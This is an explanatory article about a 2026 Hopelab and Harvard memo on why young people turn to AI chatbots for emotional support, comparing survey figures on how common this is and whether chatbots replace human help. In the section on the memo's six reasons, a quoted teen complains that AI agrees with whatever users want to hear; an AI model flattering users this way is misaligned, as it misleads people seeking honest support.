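# Why young people use AI chatbots for emotional support: the 2026 Hopelab and Harvard memo

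## What did Hopelab and the Harvard center do, and what did they report?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Young people use chatbots for homework, writing and looking things up. Some also talk to them about their troubles, such as a quarrel with a partner, nerves before a match or a bad night when nobody else is awake. Surveys can count these young people but are less useful for finding out why they would rather tell a chatbot than a friend, because respondents mostly choose from answers the designers thought of beforehand.

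In the spring of 2026, Hopelab, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and the Center for Digital Thriving at the Harvard Graduate School of Education talked in person with 30 people aged 14 to 22 about why young people use AI chatbots for emotional support. In July they published a memo for parents, educators and policymakers, *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026). It gives six reasons, largely in the participants' own words, followed by several pages of questions that the researchers could not answer.

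The memo is about general-purpose chatbots, which are conversational AI systems for many kinds of task, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their makers did not design them as friends or therapists, as the Jed Foundation, a youth mental health nonprofit, stresses in *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*. An AI companion, by contrast, is a chatbot that plays a character with whom the user has a continuing relationship. Well-known examples are Character.AI, Replika and Nomi. According to NHPR's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for young people, describes companions as "digital friends or characters." The two kinds of product differ in their intended purpose, but users are free to ignore that distinction, and researchers do not always keep to it. The research organization RAND, for example, put ChatGPT and Gemini in the same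 survey question as Character.AI.

Emotional support here means comfort, understanding or advice that someone looks for when sad, stressed, lonely or in conflict. Surveys word it differently. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on advice or help "when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed," while the Rithm Project, another group whose survey the memo cites, counted "personal and relational support." One boy in the memo asked a chatbot how to calm down before a big soccer game. He would presumably say yes to RAND's question but might well say no to the Rithm Project's, so some of the disagreement between published figures comes from the wording.

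### The two organizations and their 2024 report

Pam Omidyar founded Hopelab in 2001. Its first product was a video game for young cancer patients, staff member Josh Lavra told Romig (2025) in the interview *Play and joy are such powerful tools for change for people*. Hopelab now calls itself a "researcher, investor, and convener" for the mental health of Black, Brown and Queer young people, which largely explains whom it recruited for the memo.

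The Center for Digital Thriving is part of Project Zero, a long-running research group at Harvard's education school. It was founded by the psychologist Emily Weinstein, the sociologist Carrie James and the designer Beck Tench, with money from Susan Crown Exchange and from Pivotal Ventures, Melinda French Gates's organization. The center describes its approach to technology as "critical optimism", which means paying attention to both harms and benefits and continuing to look for solutions. The memo reflects this approach by pairing most of its worries with a possible benefit.

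Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving had already worked together, with Common Sense Media, on *Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI* (2024), which drew on two surveys from the fall of 2023. For the main survey, the research institution NORC questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,274 people aged 14 to 22, meaning one drawn or weighted to match the country's population so that its percentages generalize. About half (51%) had ever used generative AI, and only 4% used it daily or almost daily. Those who had used it did so mostly to get information (53%) and brainstorm (51%). The other uses in the results were schoolwork, pictures, music, job tasks and code, and 8% chose "something else." None of the listed uses involved feelings, so the survey could hardly have detected emotional support even if it had already been common.

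The subject came up anyway in the second survey, where 1,545 teens aged 13 to 17 answered an open question about the one thing adults should know about how teens use AI. Some wrote about company and comfort. One girl mentioned "a fake bf or friend." Another wrote, "It listens." A boy explained that people trust their AIs because an AI won't make fun of them, and advised parents to check on their kids and not tease them. Other teens said that AI helps when the people around them can't, or that it explains things better than most adults do. So teens had explicitly given at least one of the memo's six reasons, the absence of judgment, two and a half years before the 2026 conversations, and had hinted at a couple of others.

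In Common Sense Media's press release, *New Report Uncovers Young People's Patterns of Use, Excitements, and Concerns* (2024), Weinstein singled out the teens who used AI for companionship and comfort as a "compelling example" of what could inform new resources for young people. The researchers cautioned in a footnote that these answers represent the views of some teens and don't indicate how many share them. The same caution applies to the entire 2026 memo.

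### Who the 30 participants were

The memo's methods note is a little confusing about the number of participants. In it, Hopelab reports focus groups and interviews with 30 young people, then "additionally" four focus groups with 19 high school students and individual interviews with 11 "additional" people. The total must be 30 rather than 60, with the two smaller groups making up the 30, because 19 and 11 add up to 30 and the rest of the memo refers to 30 participants throughout.

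The 19 high school students came from across the United States, with help from In Tandem, a group that connects young people with organizations. According to the methods note, some of them used chatbots for emotional support and some did not. The 11 interviewees, aged 14 to 22, came through Dscout, an online platform for user research. Importantly, the researchers chose them because they said they used AI for social and emotional support.

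Both the groups and the interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the researcher has a list of topics but can follow up on a surprising answer, change the order, or drop an unproductive question. This format suits subjects where researchers don't yet know what the answers will look like, as was the case here. The conversations were part of a larger project to design a survey with young people's help, and a survey team needs to learn which answers to offer, and in what words, before it runs the survey.

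The interviews may have drawn out more intimate material than the focus groups, where students spoke in front of each other. According to survey research that the memo cites, most young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell nobody about it, so the 19 focus group students were probably not all as frank as someone alone with an interviewer. The researchers do not discuss this, and it may not have made much difference.

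The researchers also oversampled LGBTQ+ young people and young people of color, meaning they recruited more of them than their share of the population. Surveys routinely do this to get enough respondents from smaller groups to report on separately, as the 2023 survey did for Black and LGBTQ+ respondents. A survey team can then weight the answers so that the total still matches the country. Weighting doesn't apply to 30 conversations, so the oversampling affects what the researchers hear, which can be a strength in a study of this kind. A sample that matched the population might easily have missed the Black woman who said she turned to ChatGPT about microaggressions (small everyday slights, in this case racial ones) because her best friend at the time was white and would not have understood.

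### The six reasons

In the order of the memo, with the wording condensed, the reasons are these:

1. **Not burdening others.** Some participants went to a chatbot to spare friends and family who had stress of their own, like the young adult whose usual confidant had just been through a breakup and could not bear to hear about anyone else's relationship.
2. **No judgment.** Participants expected that a chatbot would not look down on them, or use what they had told it against them later.
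3. **Feeling understood.** The replies seemed to take their troubles seriously, and to one young man they read as if the chatbot had been through the same thing.
4. **Availability.** A chatbot answers at once and at any hour, including four in the morning, when one young woman wanted help with stress.
5. **A neutral view.** Friends tend to take one's side, so some participants asked a chatbot whether they were the one in the wrong.
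6. **Concrete advice.** Participants got specific steps to try where a parent had offered something general, such as going outside or focusing on the game.

These are the researchers' groupings, and others might have grouped the material differently. In the memo's closing summary, Hopelab and the center give a slightly different list, where avoiding vulnerability is a separate motive and validation is grouped with predictability. They do not explain in the methods note how they sorted what they heard into themes, and they never report how many participants named each one.

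Some of the reasons also conflict. It is hard to see how a chatbot could reliably both make people feel validated and judge their behavior without bias. Some participants saw the problem. Under the theme of neutrality, a Black teen girl complained that AI agrees with whatever the user wants to hear, and asked why anyone used to that would talk to a person who might disagree.

The researchers write that some participants were "adamantly opposed" to using AI for emotional support, while others described it as a regular part of how they cope. They do not say how many were opposed, and they list six reasons for using AI this way but none for opposing it. One young adult who found ChatGPT much more thorough than people still said that "people have AI beat for emotional warmth, honesty, and closeness," because sometimes the point is just to be near somebody for half an hour.

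### What 30 conversations can establish

The 11 interviews can establish that a reason exists and how people who have it describe it. Suppose the interviewees were a random draw from all young people who use chatbots for support, and that they spoke freely. If one in five of those users has a particular reason, the chance that at least one interviewee would mention it is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%. If only one in ten has it, the chance is about 69%. So a handful of interviews will catch most of the common reasons but can easily miss a rare one.

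Eleven interviews are too few to estimate precisely what percentage of users share a view. If 6 of the 11 interviewees had said they feared burdening their friends, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who feel that way would run from about 23% to 83%. Even that range assumes a random sample, but this group was recruited with deliberate oversampling. The researchers were right not to present any counts as estimates.

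The conversations also cannot show a trend, because they all took place in one spring. Showing a trend requires asking comparable samples much the same question at different times, as RAND did a year apart. The 2024 report cannot serve as the earlier measurement because its main survey did not ask about emotional support.

The focus groups also can't establish how chatbots affect the people who use them. One participant told the researchers that instant replies from a chatbot had made them irritable when friends were slow to answer. Nobody had measured this person's patience beforehand, and there was no comparable group without a chatbot, so the explanation is unconfirmed, though it may well be right. The six reasons for using chatbots have a milder version of this problem. For example, plenty of young people who never confide in a chatbot presumably also worry about burdening their friends.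 Testing whether that worry leads people to chatbots would require comparing those who confide in them with those who don't. The memo doesn't include that comparison, even though the focus groups included both.

The researchers also chose which quotations to include, which further limits what the memo shows. In 19 passages, they quote a participant and give that person's age group, race and gender. "Teen" means aged 14 to 17 and "young adult" means aged 18 to 22.

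| Description of the speaker | Passages |
|---|---|
| Black young adult woman | 5 |
| Multiracial young adult woman | 3 |
| White nonbinary young adult | 3 |
| Multiracial nonbinary young adult | 2 |
| Latino or Latinx young adult man | 2 |
| Black teen girl | 3 |
| Asian teen boy | 1 |

Young adults account for 15 of the 19 quoted passages and teens for 4, even though 19 of the 30 participants were high school students, most of whom are usually under 18. Most of the quotations probably come from the 11 interviewees, whom the researchers had selected because they used chatbots. This is an inference, since the memo does not match quotations to formats, and some of the high school students may have been 18 and counted as young adults. If it is right, the quotations mainly reflect people who already used chatbots and include little from the mixed group of students.

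The 19 passages probably also come from fewer than 19 participants, perhaps as few as eight. Some descriptions of the speakers repeat, and the researchers make clear only once that two speakers with the same description are different people.

A later project from overlapping teams again found privacy, accessibility and personal advice among the benefits. Caroline Figueroa, a fellow who worked with Hopelab and Stanford, has written about conversations with 48 people aged 14 to 22. *Young People's AI Use for Social and Emotional Purposes* (Figueroa, Lara Lombarde and colleagues, 2026) also describes interviews and focus groups with 48 people of those ages. But Emma Bruehlman-Senecal, research principal at Hopelab, is a coauthor, and the age range and methods match the memo's. Some of the 48 may be the same people as the memo's 30 participants, so it would be unwise to treat the agreement as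 independent confirmation.

### From "some" to "increasingly"

The memo's wording is mostly careful. Hopelab and the center write that "some young people" turn to AI for emotional support, and they call their themes "signals." Hopelab also uses "some young people" on the web page that summarizes the memo. When the researchers use the word "increasingly," they are describing AI's place in young people's lives generally, and they base that claim on other organizations' surveys.

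News coverage was less cautious than the memo. MindSite News' *More Teens Are Turning to AI for Emotional Support* credits the memo with identifying "a trend" of adolescents and young adults "increasingly" turning to chatbots instead of the people in their lives, and adds that chatbots have become a primary source of guidance for "a growing number." KTVU's television item *Why more young adults are turning to AI for emotional support* also mentions a growing number, but as background to the research rather than as its result. The growth may be real, but no one could have learned of it from these 30 people.

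The researchers are partly responsible for the other half of the MindSite sentence, "instead of the people in their lives." The memo's full title ends with "instead of humans," although its opening page uses the softer "before, or sometimes instead of." Weinstein tried to correct the impression in the same MindSite News article, saying that the young people they spoke with "aren't rejecting human connection" and that many of them were trying to protect it.

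## How many young people do this, and is the number rising?

Estimates of how many young Americans have taken their feelings or personal problems to AI range from about one in eight to more than one in three, depending on the survey and the group it counts. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found that 12% of teens had ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed children from the age of nine, found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

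RAND surveyed people aged 12 to 21 in the US about this twice in 2025. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 13.1% in the spring. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) put it at 19.2% in November. *AI and Teenagers*, by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that tries to prevent youth violence, reported that a quarter of teenagers in England and Wales had turned to chatbots for mental health support in the previous year.

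| Survey | Dates | Respondents | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McBain and colleagues (RAND, spring) | February–March 2025 | 1,058 people aged 12–21, US | Ever sought advice or help from generative AI when feeling sad, angry or nervous | 13.1% of all |
| Youth Endowment Fund | May 16–July 2, 2025 | 10,835 teens aged 13–17, England and Wales | Used AI chatbots for mental health support in the past year | 25% of all |
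| McClain and colleagues (Pew) | September 25–October 9, 2025 | 1,458 teens aged 13–17, US | Ever used AI chatbots "to get emotional support or advice" | 12% of all |
| McBain and colleagues (RAND, November) | November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12–21, US | Ever asked an AI chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% of all |
| Common Sense Media | March 18–26, 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9–17, US | How often they use AI for "discussing your feelings or personal problems" | 37% of AI users |

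### Why the figures are so far apart

Common Sense Media's 37% is a share of the children who use AI. Since 86% of the children use it, about 32% of all of them (0.37 × 0.86) had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about 8% of all the children, also agreed that they sometimes feel AI understands them better than most people do. Pew's 12% is a share of all teens. Since 64% of teens use chatbots, the share among users would be about 19%.

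On the same basis, Common Sense Media's figure is therefore still 32% and Pew's is 12%, and comparing the same ages widens the gap. Common Sense Media included children aged 9 to 12, who talk to AI about their feelings less than teenagers do. Among AI users, the share who did so was 29% at ages 9 to 12, 39% at 13 to 15 and 48% at 16 and 17. Including children who don't use AI lowers those shares to roughly 24%, 35% and 44%. That makes about 38% of all 13- to 17-year-olds, three times what Pew found for the same ages less than six months earlier.

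Age helps explain the gap between the Pew and RAND figures. In November, 24.1% of RAND's respondents aged 18 to 21 had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice. Without them, the RAND figure falls to about 16%, which covers ages 12 to 17. The remaining four-point difference from Pew's 12% could be due to chance, given the sample sizes.

The wording probably explains much of the gap between the Pew and Common Sense Media figures, since a teenager can discuss a personal problem without looking for emotional support. Common Sense Media also defined AI broadly, including Google's search summaries and writing assistants such as Grammarly, while McClain and colleagues at Pew asked only about chatbots. Common Sense Media also had children answer on a frequency scale instead of yes or no. Of the 37 points, 14 came from children who do this less than once a month, and some of them might have answered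 no to a yes-or-no question.

The scale can't be the whole explanation, though. Even not counting those occasional users, 23% of AI users, or about 20% of all children, discuss their feelings with AI at least monthly. RAND's figure for monthly use in November was about 8%, even though its respondents were older and would be expected to do it more.

A survey from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital shows an even stranger mismatch with Pew's. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 teens in the United States, Brazil and France who had used a chatbot. In that survey, conducted in November and December 2025, 31% of the Americans said they used chatbots "often" or "almost always" to express thoughts and feelings, compared with 34% in Brazil and 14% in France. If the American figure held for the 64%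 of teens who use chatbots in Pew's survey, about 20% of all American teens would be doing this often, but Pew found that only 12% had ever sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Presumably many teens express thoughts to a chatbot without wanting support or advice.

Even surveys with similar wording can get different results. In New Zealand, the online safety organization Netsafe (2026) reported that 30% of 1,202 young people had used AI for advice or emotional support. That is two and a half times Pew's result, though Pew used nearly the same phrase.

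The Youth Endowment Fund's figure for use in the past year is 25%, twice Pew's figure for teenagers who had ever used chatbots this way, although a question about the past year should produce a lower figure. The difference in time window probably matters little for most teenagers, because ChatGPT was less than three years old when both surveys took place and the two periods cover nearly the same experience.

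### How the surveys found their respondents

Pew, RAND and Common Sense Media used panels that recruit households mainly through random samples of addresses. For the British survey, the polling company Savanta recruited 10,835 teenagers through commercial online panels and filled quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, violence and vulnerability 2025* (2025). Quotas make a sample resemble the population in those five respects, but they don't correct for the possibility that teenagers who answer online surveys for rewards also spend more time with chatbots.

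The sample of more than 10,000 keeps the margin of error from chance alone below one percentage point, but it doesn't reduce any bias in who joins the panels. The 25% is also far above the 2.7% from a survey in English schools. It would be wise to treat the 25% as a rough figure and to put more trust in comparisons within the survey, such as the finding in the Youth Endowment Fund's *Mental health and experiences of violence* (2025) that more teenagers had used chatbots than mental health websites or telephone helplines.

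Random recruitment has its own weakness, because most people decline. The response rate was 1.2% for Pew and 4% for Common Sense Media, counting everyone who dropped out at any stage from joining the panel to finishing the questionnaire. If people interested in AI were more likely to take part, weighting may not correct for it.

Teenagers may also hide that they use chatbots this way. McClain and colleagues reached them through their parents. Of those parents, 58% said they would not be OK with their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot, and only 18% said they would. A teenager who thinks a parent might see the screen has a reason to answer no, so Pew's 12% could be somewhat low, though nobody knows by how much.

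Nonresponse could have inflated the most recent British figure. The University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) reports that a quarter of the 2,020 Bath students surveyed had used generative AI for mental health support in the previous six months, but only 9.1% of the students invited had replied. If students who use AI this way were twice as likely as others to answer, the survey would have produced 25% even if the true share were about 14%. The Bath researchers also caution that one university may not represent students across the country, and they are preparing a study at several universities.

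### Did the number rise during 2025?

The number has certainly risen since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but it is harder to tell whether it is still rising. Of these surveys, only RAND's provide two measurements from similar questions, and the increase from 13.1% to 19.2% is the main evidence for recent growth.

Reports differ on the size of that increase. RAND announced a rise of "more than 40%" over the past year, and the exact figures give 47%. Powell (2026) gave 60% in the Harvard Gazette article *AI use surging for mental health help among young people*, which is the increase you get if you round the two results to one in eight and one in five. The surveys were also less than a year apart. McBain and colleagues date the earlier survey to 2024 in their 2026 article, but in their original article they report running it in February and March 2025, about nine months before the November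 survey.

Could the difference be chance? If both surveys had been simple random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.131 × 0.869 / 1,058 + 0.192 × 0.808 / 1,009) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The observed difference is 6.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 9.3 points, and chance is a poor explanation.

Neither sample was that simple, however. In the spring, only 147 respondents were aged 18 to 21, and RAND weighted them to represent 37% of the population. Heavy weighting makes a sample less precise than its size suggests. The design effect measures this loss as the factor by which the variance grows. Common Sense Media reports a design effect of 1.77 for its own survey. If the same factor applied to both RAND surveys, the interval would widen to between 1.9 and 10.3 points, which still excludes zero. The factor would have to reach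 about 3.7 before chance could plausibly explain the whole rise.

A change in the age mix explains a little of the rise. After weighting, 12- to 14-year-olds made up 30% of the spring sample but only 20% of the November one, and they are the least likely to ask chatbots for this kind of advice. They cover three of the ten ages from 12 to 21, so they should make up about 30% of the sample, and the spring mix looks more realistic. Applying that mix to the November answers lowers the November result from 19.2% to about 18%. This figure is approximate because it uses unweighted rates for the two younger groups. A rise of roughly five points remains, with an interval from just under one point to about nine.

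Nearly all of this growth was among minors. The share among 18- to 21-year-olds went from 22.2% to 24.1%, a change well within the margin of error for a group of 147. Among those aged 12 to 17, the share implied by RAND's totals roughly doubled, from about 8% to about 16%, although the younger age mix in the spring also accounts for part of that increase.

The questions had also changed. In the spring, RAND asked about "generative AI" and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Snapchat's My AI as examples. In November it asked about "AI chatbots" and added Character.AI and Meta AI. It also added "stressed" to the feelings it asked about, which had been sad, angry and nervous. Stress is probably the most common of the four, and a student who once asked ChatGPT how to get through exam week might have said no in March and yes in November without having done anything new. RAND also used two panels in the spring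 and only one in the fall. McBain and colleagues mention the "slightly different wording" in their article, but the press release only calls the surveys similar.

So the share of young people who had ever done this probably did rise in 2025, but by less than the headlines suggest.

### More people trying it, but perhaps not more regulars

The spring and November surveys give a different picture of regular use. In the spring, 65.5% of those who had sought such advice did so at least monthly. By November this had dropped to 42.8%. Multiplying by the share of users in each survey gives the regular users as a percentage of all young people:

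| | Spring 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever sought advice | 13.1% | 19.2% |
| At least monthly | 8.6% | 8.2% |
| Less than monthly | 4.5% | 11.0% |

On these figures, the whole increase came from people who hardly ever do it, while the share of regular users stayed about the same. This is partly to be expected from a question about whether people have "ever" done it. Someone who tried it once in April still counts as a user in November and in every later survey, so the total can rise even if no more people do it in any given month.

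The estimate of no change in regular use is imprecise. Assuming the same design effect as before, the change could be anything from a fall of 3.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.8, which would mean a third more regular users. The new wording slightly supports the finding that regular use did not rise, because adding stress and more examples to the question should, if anything, have increased the number of regular users. The growth in occasional use is more doubtful, since the new wording could have produced some of it by reminding people of minor episodes.

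RAND's latest figures are now a year old. Common Sense Media says its March survey is the first in a series that will include new groups of children in later years, so it will eventually have its own trend data. Its higher figure is not evidence of growth since RAND's November survey, because the two surveys used different questions.

### Who turns to chatbots this way

Older teenagers use chatbots for emotional support more than younger ones do in every survey that separates them. In the November RAND survey, about one in ten 12- to 14-year-olds did so (only 23 respondents), compared with almost one in five 15- to 17-year-olds and one in four 18- to 21-year-olds.

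The surveys differ on whether girls do this more than boys. In November, McBain and colleagues found that 25% of girls and young women had asked for such advice, compared with about 14% of boys and young men. In the spring, the same team had found no significant difference. McClain and colleagues report that boys and girls use chatbots for broadly the same things, and Bickham and colleagues found that American boys used them more than girls did to express their emotions. This is a guess, but girls may be more willing to ask for advice about sadness or stress, while boys who use chatbots heavily use them for many different things.

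The evidence on race is also unclear. In Pew's survey, 21% of Black teens had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic teens and 8% of White teens. In November, RAND found no such difference in whether people had ever done this. Among those who had, the odds of doing it at least monthly were more than five times as high for Black respondents as for White respondents, but only 16 of the users were Black, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.4 to 21.

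Young people with more problems are more likely to turn to a chatbot for support. In RAND's November survey, 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had also asked a chatbot about it, compared with about 17% of the rest. At Bath, more than a third of students with very low wellbeing had used AI for support. The Youth Endowment Fund found that 38% of teenage victims of serious violence and 44% of teenagers who had committed it had used chatbots this way, compared with 23% of teenagers with no such experience.

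Among the AI users in Common Sense Media's survey, lonely children were also more likely to have discussed their feelings or problems with AI. Of those who feel lonely at least some of the time, 45% had done so, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely. The share was 48% among children who find it very or pretty hard to make friends, 41% among those who find it a little hard, and 31% among those who don't find it hard at all.

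These percentages imply that about 43% of the AI users felt lonely at least sometimes, and that they made up only about half of those who had talked to AI about their feelings. The other half were hardly ever lonely, so this is not mainly something lonely children do.

Lonely children differ more from other children in where they would go first with their feelings or personal problems. Given a choice between a trusted adult, a friend, an AI chatbot, someone else or nobody, only 5% of all the children chose a chatbot. The figure was 14% among those who often feel lonely and 3% among those who hardly ever or never do.

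## Do they use chatbots instead of people, or as well?

The memo's title ends with "instead of humans," which could mean several things. Someone might go to a chatbot first, asking it at night and telling a friend the next day. Someone else might tell a chatbot about one problem they would otherwise have told a friend about, and still tell that friend everything else. A third person might stop confiding in people altogether.

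Someone who asks a chatbot first and a friend afterwards is using the chatbot as a supplement, in addition to help from people. The other two cases are substitution, where the chatbot takes the place of a conversation with a person. Losing one conversation is very different from losing all of them, and much of the disagreement about this subject comes from confusing the two.

### What the participants described

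The memo's clearest example of someone turning to a chatbot before people is a young woman who said, "I go to ChatGPT first before going to people." She didn't want to wait two or three days for a call or a text. In her account she still goes to people second, but if the chatbot's answer is good enough, she may never get to them. Someone can start using a chatbot instead of people this way without deciding to.

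More of the participants described keeping one problem, or one kind of problem, from a particular person. The clearest case is a young woman whose best friend sometimes treated her worries as a joke. She told the friend part of what was bothering her, was glad she hadn't told her everything, and felt she didn't have to hide anything from the AI. A less clear case is the young adult who stopped talking to a friend about a partner because the friend had just been through a breakup and no longer wanted to hear about it. Without a chatbot, this person may have talked to another friend, or to nobody.

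Kale, who wrote about the memo for Hopelab's website, doesn't see AI as a replacement for the people in their life, but has used it when a feeling came on suddenly and they wanted someone to keep them company through it.

None of the people quoted in the memo describe giving up on others altogether. The closest is a young man who felt empty one night and had nobody to talk to, because he didn't talk to many people anymore. A young adult who was estranged from their family used chatbots for the advice an older person might have given, since all their friends were their own age. In both cases, the human support was already missing. Another young man preferred chatbots to therapy, which Hopelab gives as an example of young people passing over people, "and even the experts," they have access to. He did substitute a chatbot for a therapist, but he may well have kept talking to his friends.

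### Most users also get help from people

The largest survey to ask about this is the 2025 OxWell Student Survey, which students filled in at English schools between February and May 2025. Hannah Okechukwu and colleagues at the University of Oxford analyzed the survey and published the results in *npj Mental Health Research* in October 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* that 662 of the 24,132 students, or 2.7%, had used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support in the past year.

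Of those 662, 92.1% had also had other support during the year. This included support from friends, family and school staff as well as professionals, and 46.1% had used formal health or social care services. Only about 52 students in the whole sample, or one in 460, had used a chatbot and no other support. Yet 63.2% of the chatbot users wanted more support than they had received. Okechukwu told Dolan that this combination surprised her, but the students may have turned to chatbots because the help they already had wasn't enough.

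The 2.7% is far below the 25% that the Youth Endowment Fund reported for teenagers in England and Wales at about the same time. The OxWell researchers listed chatbots among sources of mental health support, from websites to clinics. A student who had asked ChatGPT about a quarrel would probably not consider that mental health support, and might not tick anything. The students were also young, with an average age of 14. Nearly 8,000 of the 32,102 who agreed to take part stopped before these questions, and most of the schools were in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, so the figure may not hold for England as a whole.

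The same list affects the 92.1% figure. *Networks of care for the modern adolescent* reports that in the 2023 round of the survey, only 27% of students had sought any mental health support in the past year, and more than half of those had combined several sources. The chatbot users in the 2025 round are therefore mostly students who were already looking for help, and people who look for help tend to look in more than one place. Students who talk to a chatbot about their feelings without thinking of it as seeking help may have more or fewer people to turn to.

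Studies of other groups also link chatbots with professional help. McBain and colleagues at RAND found that recent contact with a physician about mental health was associated with more chatbot use in the United States. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed students and members of the public who used chatbots this way, and most were receiving or had received professional support. None of these studies suggests that the typical user has nobody else to turn to.

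One figure that seems to support this is probably very weak evidence. Particle News' *Two in Five English Teens Use AI Chatbots for Advice or Company* reports on a survey by OnSide, an English youth charity, of 5,035 people aged 11 to 18. It found that 39% had turned to chatbots for advice, support or company, and 61% had never chosen a chatbot over a human for such needs. Because the two figures add up to exactly 100%, the 61% are probably the young people who had never used a chatbot for this at all.

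### Some users turn to AI more than to people

The Rithm Project, a nonprofit that focuses on human connection in the age of AI, asked more directly about choosing between AI and people. It surveyed 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 across the United States for a report published in March 2026, and sorted them into four clusters by how they mainly used AI. The 74's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* gives the size of each cluster, and Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes how the clusters differed socially.

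| Main use of AI | Share of respondents | Social life |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely or never uses it | 28% | The most isolated cluster |
| Information and tasks | 39% | The strongest social lives and wellbeing |
| Personal and relational support | 18% | Divided between people who confide in others and people who don't |
| Talking to AI characters | 15% | The most signs of high-risk use |

Hopelab and the Center for Digital Thriving cite this survey in the memo for the statement that "18% of American teens" use AI for personal and relational support, but the 18% is a share of all respondents, who were as old as 24. Fisher, who advised on the study, gives it as a share of "young people" in *What we miss when we're missing relationship data*. The share among teens alone is probably a little lower, since older teens and young adults do this more than younger teens in the other surveys. The 18% also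 doesn't include everyone who gets emotional support from AI, because each respondent went into only one cluster and some of those who talk to AI characters presumably do so for comfort.

The memo also cites a Rithm Project figure that nearly half of the "teens" who get emotional support from chatbots go to them more often than to other people. "Teens" may well be the same slip here, and refer to everyone from 13 to 24. If the figure describes the 18% cluster, the young people who turn to AI more often than to people make up at most 9% of the whole sample. That is a far larger share than in the English study, where only a handful of students had used a chatbot and nothing else.

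The researchers divided that cluster into two types. "Social processors" talk to AI about their feelings but rarely or never turn to it more than to people when they are upset, and most of them always have someone to turn to. "Private processors" are likely to choose AI over people. According to Fisher, only 7% of them always have someone to turn to, and they are more than twice as likely as social processors to feel an urge to use AI more and more. The 74 reports that both types say they have lots of friends, so private processors might have friends but feel unable to bring their problems to them.

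The survey can't show whether AI pulled the private processors away from their friends or whether they already felt unable to confide in anyone before they used a chatbot, because each person answered it only once. The most isolated respondents hardly used AI, but Spark & Stitch Institute notes that they also had the lowest socioeconomic status, so comparing them with the users provides little evidence about how AI affects a person's social life.

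Fifty-three percent of respondents said they set clear boundaries and used AI alongside human support rather than instead of it. Not all of the other 47% use AI as a substitute for people, since they presumably include most of the 28% who hardly use it and have no need of boundaries.

### When there was no help to replace

Surgo Health, a health data company, surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in October and November 2025. The Jed Foundation helped design the questions on seeking help and interpret the answers. Lead researcher Shums Alikhan told Hepburn, in *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?*, that about a third of those who had used generative AI for their mental health used it as a substitute for professional care. The other two-thirds used it as a complement.

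These fractions come from a small group. The Jed Foundation's press release gives Surgo's 12% who had used AI for their mental health as a share of those who reported mental health struggles, though it is often given as a share of all young people, as in MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026). WCBM's *Youth and AI* reports that only around half of the sample had struggled in the past two years. Half of the sample of 1,340 is 670 people, 12% of those is about 80, and the third who used AI in place of care is about 27. Even for a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that third would run from about 23% to 43%. Those using AI in place of care would make up only about 2% of all young people.

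Accounts of the study also differ in what they mean by "substitute". MacPhee and Sgaier, who head the two organizations, write in *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care* that about a third of users relied on AI as their "only source of support". But they compare this third with people who used AI before, after or alongside professional support. On that basis, a girl who talks to her mother every evening but has never seen a therapist could count as having no support except AI. The third probably includes some people like her, so it is a poor estimate of how many young people have only a chatbot.

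The study also reports why young people went without professional help. Those who used AI as a substitute for care were two and a half times as likely to say they hadn't known they could get professional help. Others mentioned cost, insurance, transportation and a lack of support from parents. Many young people are in this position: McBain and colleagues at RAND cite a finding that four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services.

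Calling this substitution is a little misleading. If a boy doesn't know he could see a counselor, ChatGPT hasn't replaced one, because without ChatGPT he would most likely have gone without help or searched the internet. The chatbot might still affect whether he gets help later, by telling him that counselors exist or by making him feel just well enough to stop looking. But he differs from the young man in the memo who could have gone to therapy and preferred a chatbot, and a survey that records only whether someone used AI without professional care would count them in the same group.

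### Why the surveys don't refute the interviews

The English survey and the memo seem at first to contradict each other. In the survey, more than nine in ten chatbot users also get help elsewhere, but the memo describes young people going to chatbots instead of humans.

The survey covers a whole year, while the interviews are about particular occasions. Suppose a girl has twelve bad days in a year, and on each one there is an independent 80% chance that she tells only a chatbot. The chance that she talks to a person at least once is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. A survey that asks about the past year would almost always record her as having human support as well, even though she told only the chatbot on most of her bad days. So the 92.1% is consistent with students often using chatbots instead of people, and equally consistent with students telling their friends everything they told the chatbot.

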